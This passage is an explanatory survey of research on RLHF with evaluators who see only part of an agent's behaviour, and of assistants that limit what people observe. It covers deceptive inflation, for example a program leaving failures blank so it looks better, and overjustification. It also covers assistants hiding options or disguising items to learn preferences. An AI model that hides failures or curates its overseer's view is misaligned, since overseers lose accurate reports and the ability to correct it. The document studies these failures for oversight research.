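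These scores measure how well the agent influences a simulated observer, but a person who saw the agent pacing in and out of view might decide that it was lost.

### Feedback from an evaluator with a partial view

An agent can also adapt to an observer without simulating one, if the observer's judgements determine how it is trained. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which developers use to train chat assistants, people compare examples of a system's behaviour. An algorithm estimates from their choices how much they value different behaviours, and trains the system to score higher on that estimate.

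Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study what happens when the evaluator sees only part of the behaviour. Let $G(\tau)$ be the true value of trajectory $\tau$ to the evaluator, and let $B(\tau \mid o)$ be the probability they assign to $\tau$ after seeing $o$. They judge $o$ by its expected value,

$$(BG)(o) = \sum_\tau B(\tau \mid o)\,G(\tau),$$

and prefer $o$ to $o'$ with probability $\sigma\big(\beta[(BG)(o) - (BG)(o')]\big)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The standard algorithm treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything. If $O(\tau)$ is the observation that $\tau$ always produces, the algorithm therefore learns

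$$G_{obs}(\tau) = (BG)(O(\tau))$$

instead of $G(\tau)$, up to a constant, and so rewards behaviour that looks good.

Lang and colleagues define two failures that can result, both relative to a truly optimal policy. In *deceptive inflation*, the evaluator overestimates the agent's results by more on average, so the agent looks better. In *overjustification*, the evaluator underestimates the results by less, but the agent achieves less. For example, a student might spend a whole meeting proving how hard they worked and leave no time to plan the next steps.

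They prove that if observations are deterministic, and the policy that looks best has a higher apparent average value but a lower true average value than the truly best policy, then the policy that looks best must show at least one of these failures. A policy's apparent average value minus its true average value equals its average overestimate minus its average underestimate. This difference is larger for the policy that looks best, so its average overestimate must be larger than the truly best policy's, or its average underestimate must be smaller.

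Suppose, for example, that a program attempts a job that succeeds half the time. Success is worth 10, a reported failure is worth 0, and an unreported failure is worth −2 because nobody can fix it. The program can report a failure or leave a blank. The evaluator thinks a blank is equally likely to mean success or an unreported failure, and so gives it an expected value of 4.

In a second job, also with a 50% chance of success, the program normally reports only failures. If there is no report, the evaluator thinks the program is equally likely to have succeeded or never tried, and not trying is worth 0. The program can instead keep a full log, which subtracts 1 from the job's value because the evaluator has to read it.

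| Job | Way of working | True average value | Apparent average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Report failures | 5 | 5 |
| First | Leave failures blank | 4 | 7 |
| Second | Report only failures | 5 | 2.5 |
| Second | Keep a full log | 4 | 4 |

Training on this feedback favours the worse method in both jobs. The first job is a case of deceptive inflation and the second is a case of overjustification. If the evaluator in the first job knew that the program left failures blank, they would recognise every blank as a failure, and the apparent value would fall to the true value of 4. Lang and colleagues note that the general problem disappears for an ideal evaluator who knows the policy, but they consider such an evaluator unrealistic.

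They also trained simulated agents on two similar software-installation tasks. In one task, the agent's behaviour changed at exactly the level of evaluator suspicion the theory predicted, and in the other, the theory was wrong in only four of the settings tested. The evaluators were simulated too, so the experiments check the mathematics but don't show how people would judge such agents.

### Recovering the evaluator's preferences

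A learner that knows what the evaluator believes after each observation can sometimes correct for the missing information. With unlimited comparisons, it can find $BG$ up to a constant. Some change to $G$ will still escape it if the change averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs after every observation. These changes form the *kernel* of $B$. Only changes that some reward function could produce are relevant, and these form the *image* of $\Gamma$, the rule that adds up rewards along a trajectory. Lang and colleagues prove that the feedback determines $G$ up to a constant if and only if

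$$\ker B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma = \{0\}.$$

In the first job, the comparisons show that, relative to a failure message, a success message is worth 10 more and a blank is worth 4 more. If the learner knows that the evaluator gives success a probability of 0.5 after a blank, it can find the value $x$ of an unreported failure, relative to a reported one, from $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5x = 4$. This gives $x = -2$, so the learner correctly prefers to report failures.

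That calculation assumes that success is worth the same whether or not the program reports failures. Without this assumption, the feedback may be ambiguous, because a success message looks the same in both cases. If the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely, the learner can infer from the message only that the average value of success across them is 10. Success might be worth 0 when the program reports failures and 20 when it doesn't, in which case leaving failures blank would be better.

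The learner also has to know the evaluator's beliefs accurately. Lang and colleagues prove that when the condition holds, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. But small errors can still affect a close decision. If the learner assumed 0.4 instead of 0.5 in the first job, it would calculate $x = 0$ and find no difference between reporting failures and leaving them blank.

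In a test with four settings, a method that accounted for the evaluator's partial view found the truly best policy in three, while the standard method found it in none. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback in that setting was still ambiguous.

### Modelling the evaluator's beliefs

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that people judge behaviour by a limited set of features, since few evaluators work out a probability for every possible trajectory. The true value of a trajectory is the sum of its feature strengths, each weighted by how much the evaluator likes that feature. The evaluator's feedback uses the same weights, but applies them to the feature strengths they believe are present.

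In one example, a child called Alice rates four stories:

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear plot | Scariness | Moral lessons | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The second and fourth ratings give a weight of 2 for non-linear plots and −1 for moral lessons. The others then give −2 for rule-breaking and 1 for scariness. In general, the feedback is sufficient if the true features of every possible trajectory are a weighted sum of the features the evaluator perceived in the examples.

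A learner can sometimes infer an evaluator's goals even when the evaluator has mistaken beliefs. Suppose an evaluator rates a piece of code as valid without noticing its security flaw. If they never notice a flaw in any example, the learner can't tell from their feedback how much they dislike flaws, and might conclude that they like them. Adding an example where they do notice one fixes this, provided the learner knows which flaw the evaluator missed. If the two pieces of code seem identical to the evaluator apart from the flaw they noticed, the difference between the ratings is the value they place on that flaw.

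Lang and Forré also show that the learner doesn't need an exact model of the evaluator. A broader model works if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model can, and if the feedback leaves no ambiguity within it. Removing that ambiguity may take more feedback or extra assumptions than a narrower model would need. In one small grid, the evaluator couldn't see whether a hand was above or below a button. Assuming that the evaluator valued mirror-image situations equally was enough to recover their preferences.

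For practical use, Lang and Forré suggest building the broader model from the internal representations of a large AI model. It would have to reproduce both what the evaluator understands and what the evaluator fails to notice. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal and have not tested it.

### Helpers that reduce what a person sees

An agent may have a reason to limit someone's view even if it wants exactly what they want. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study a person and an AI assistant who share a reward function that only the person knows at the start. Each may see things the other doesn't. An action by the assistant *interferes with observations* if another action would have had the same effects and immediate reward but given the person a strictly more informative view, in Blackwell's sense.

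Suppose a person wants to install one of ten versions of a program and sees a list of the available ones. Only the assistant knows which are compatible with her other software. It can't send her a message, but it can remove versions from the list. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible ones. If four versions are available and only one is compatible, this raises her chance of choosing correctly from 1/4 to 1. Emmons and colleagues use this example to prove that in some games every optimal pair of policies requires the assistant to interfere with what the person sees.

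This is consistent with the rule that more information never hurts a single decision-maker, who can always ignore it. The shortened list carries information that the full list lacks, because what the assistant removes depends on what it knows. Someone who knows the assistant's policy can tell from the shortened list which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues therefore give a second definition of interference, which compares whole policies and assumes that the person knows the assistant's policy. They prove that some optimal pair of policies never interferes under this definition. If a more informative policy exists, the assistant can switch to it, and the person can garble the extra information and act as before.

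A person who knows the assistant's policy can form calibrated beliefs from a shortened list, but one who thinks the list is complete may wrongly conclude that the omitted versions don't exist. An outside observer who sees an assistant withhold information can't conclude from that alone that the assistant's goals differ from the person's.

The assistant doesn't need to interfere if it knows nothing that the person doesn't, provided that both act optimally. It also doesn't need to interfere if it can tell her what it knows, although Emmons and colleagues point out that real messages take time to read and may be misunderstood.

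An assistant may also interfere to learn what the person wants. Suppose it will later have to choose between two types of computer for her, but only one type is available now. It can learn her preference by making one of the available machines look like the other type and seeing which she chooses. This counts as interference under both definitions. The assistant doesn't need to do this if it and the person can exchange messages.

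The single-person rule can fail when the person is noisily rational. Suppose one of two commands is worth 0 and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A person who reads a summary learns which is better, and one who reads a manual also learns by how much. With $\beta = 1$, the average payoff is 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because a person who learns that the difference is only 1 chooses the worse command more often. Emmons and colleagues motivate the example by saying that people are more likely to misread a long manual, but their formula doesn't include reading difficulty, so the result depends on assuming that people make more mistakes when less is at stake.

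They also simulated a choice among five products. Each product's value is the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1, one visible to the person and the other possibly visible to the assistant. The assistant can hide products, and does best to hide those with the lowest numbers on its side. For a person who always picks the highest number she sees, the average values are:

| Products hidden | Assistant sees none of its numbers | Assistant sees all of its numbers |
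|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

Hiding products uses the assistant's information but wastes some of the person's. An assistant with no information of its own should therefore hide nothing, while a fully informed one should hide two or three products. In the simulations with noisily rational people, hiding more products also worked better as the assistant saw more of its own numbers. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by leaving only one product visible, which meant making the choice itself.
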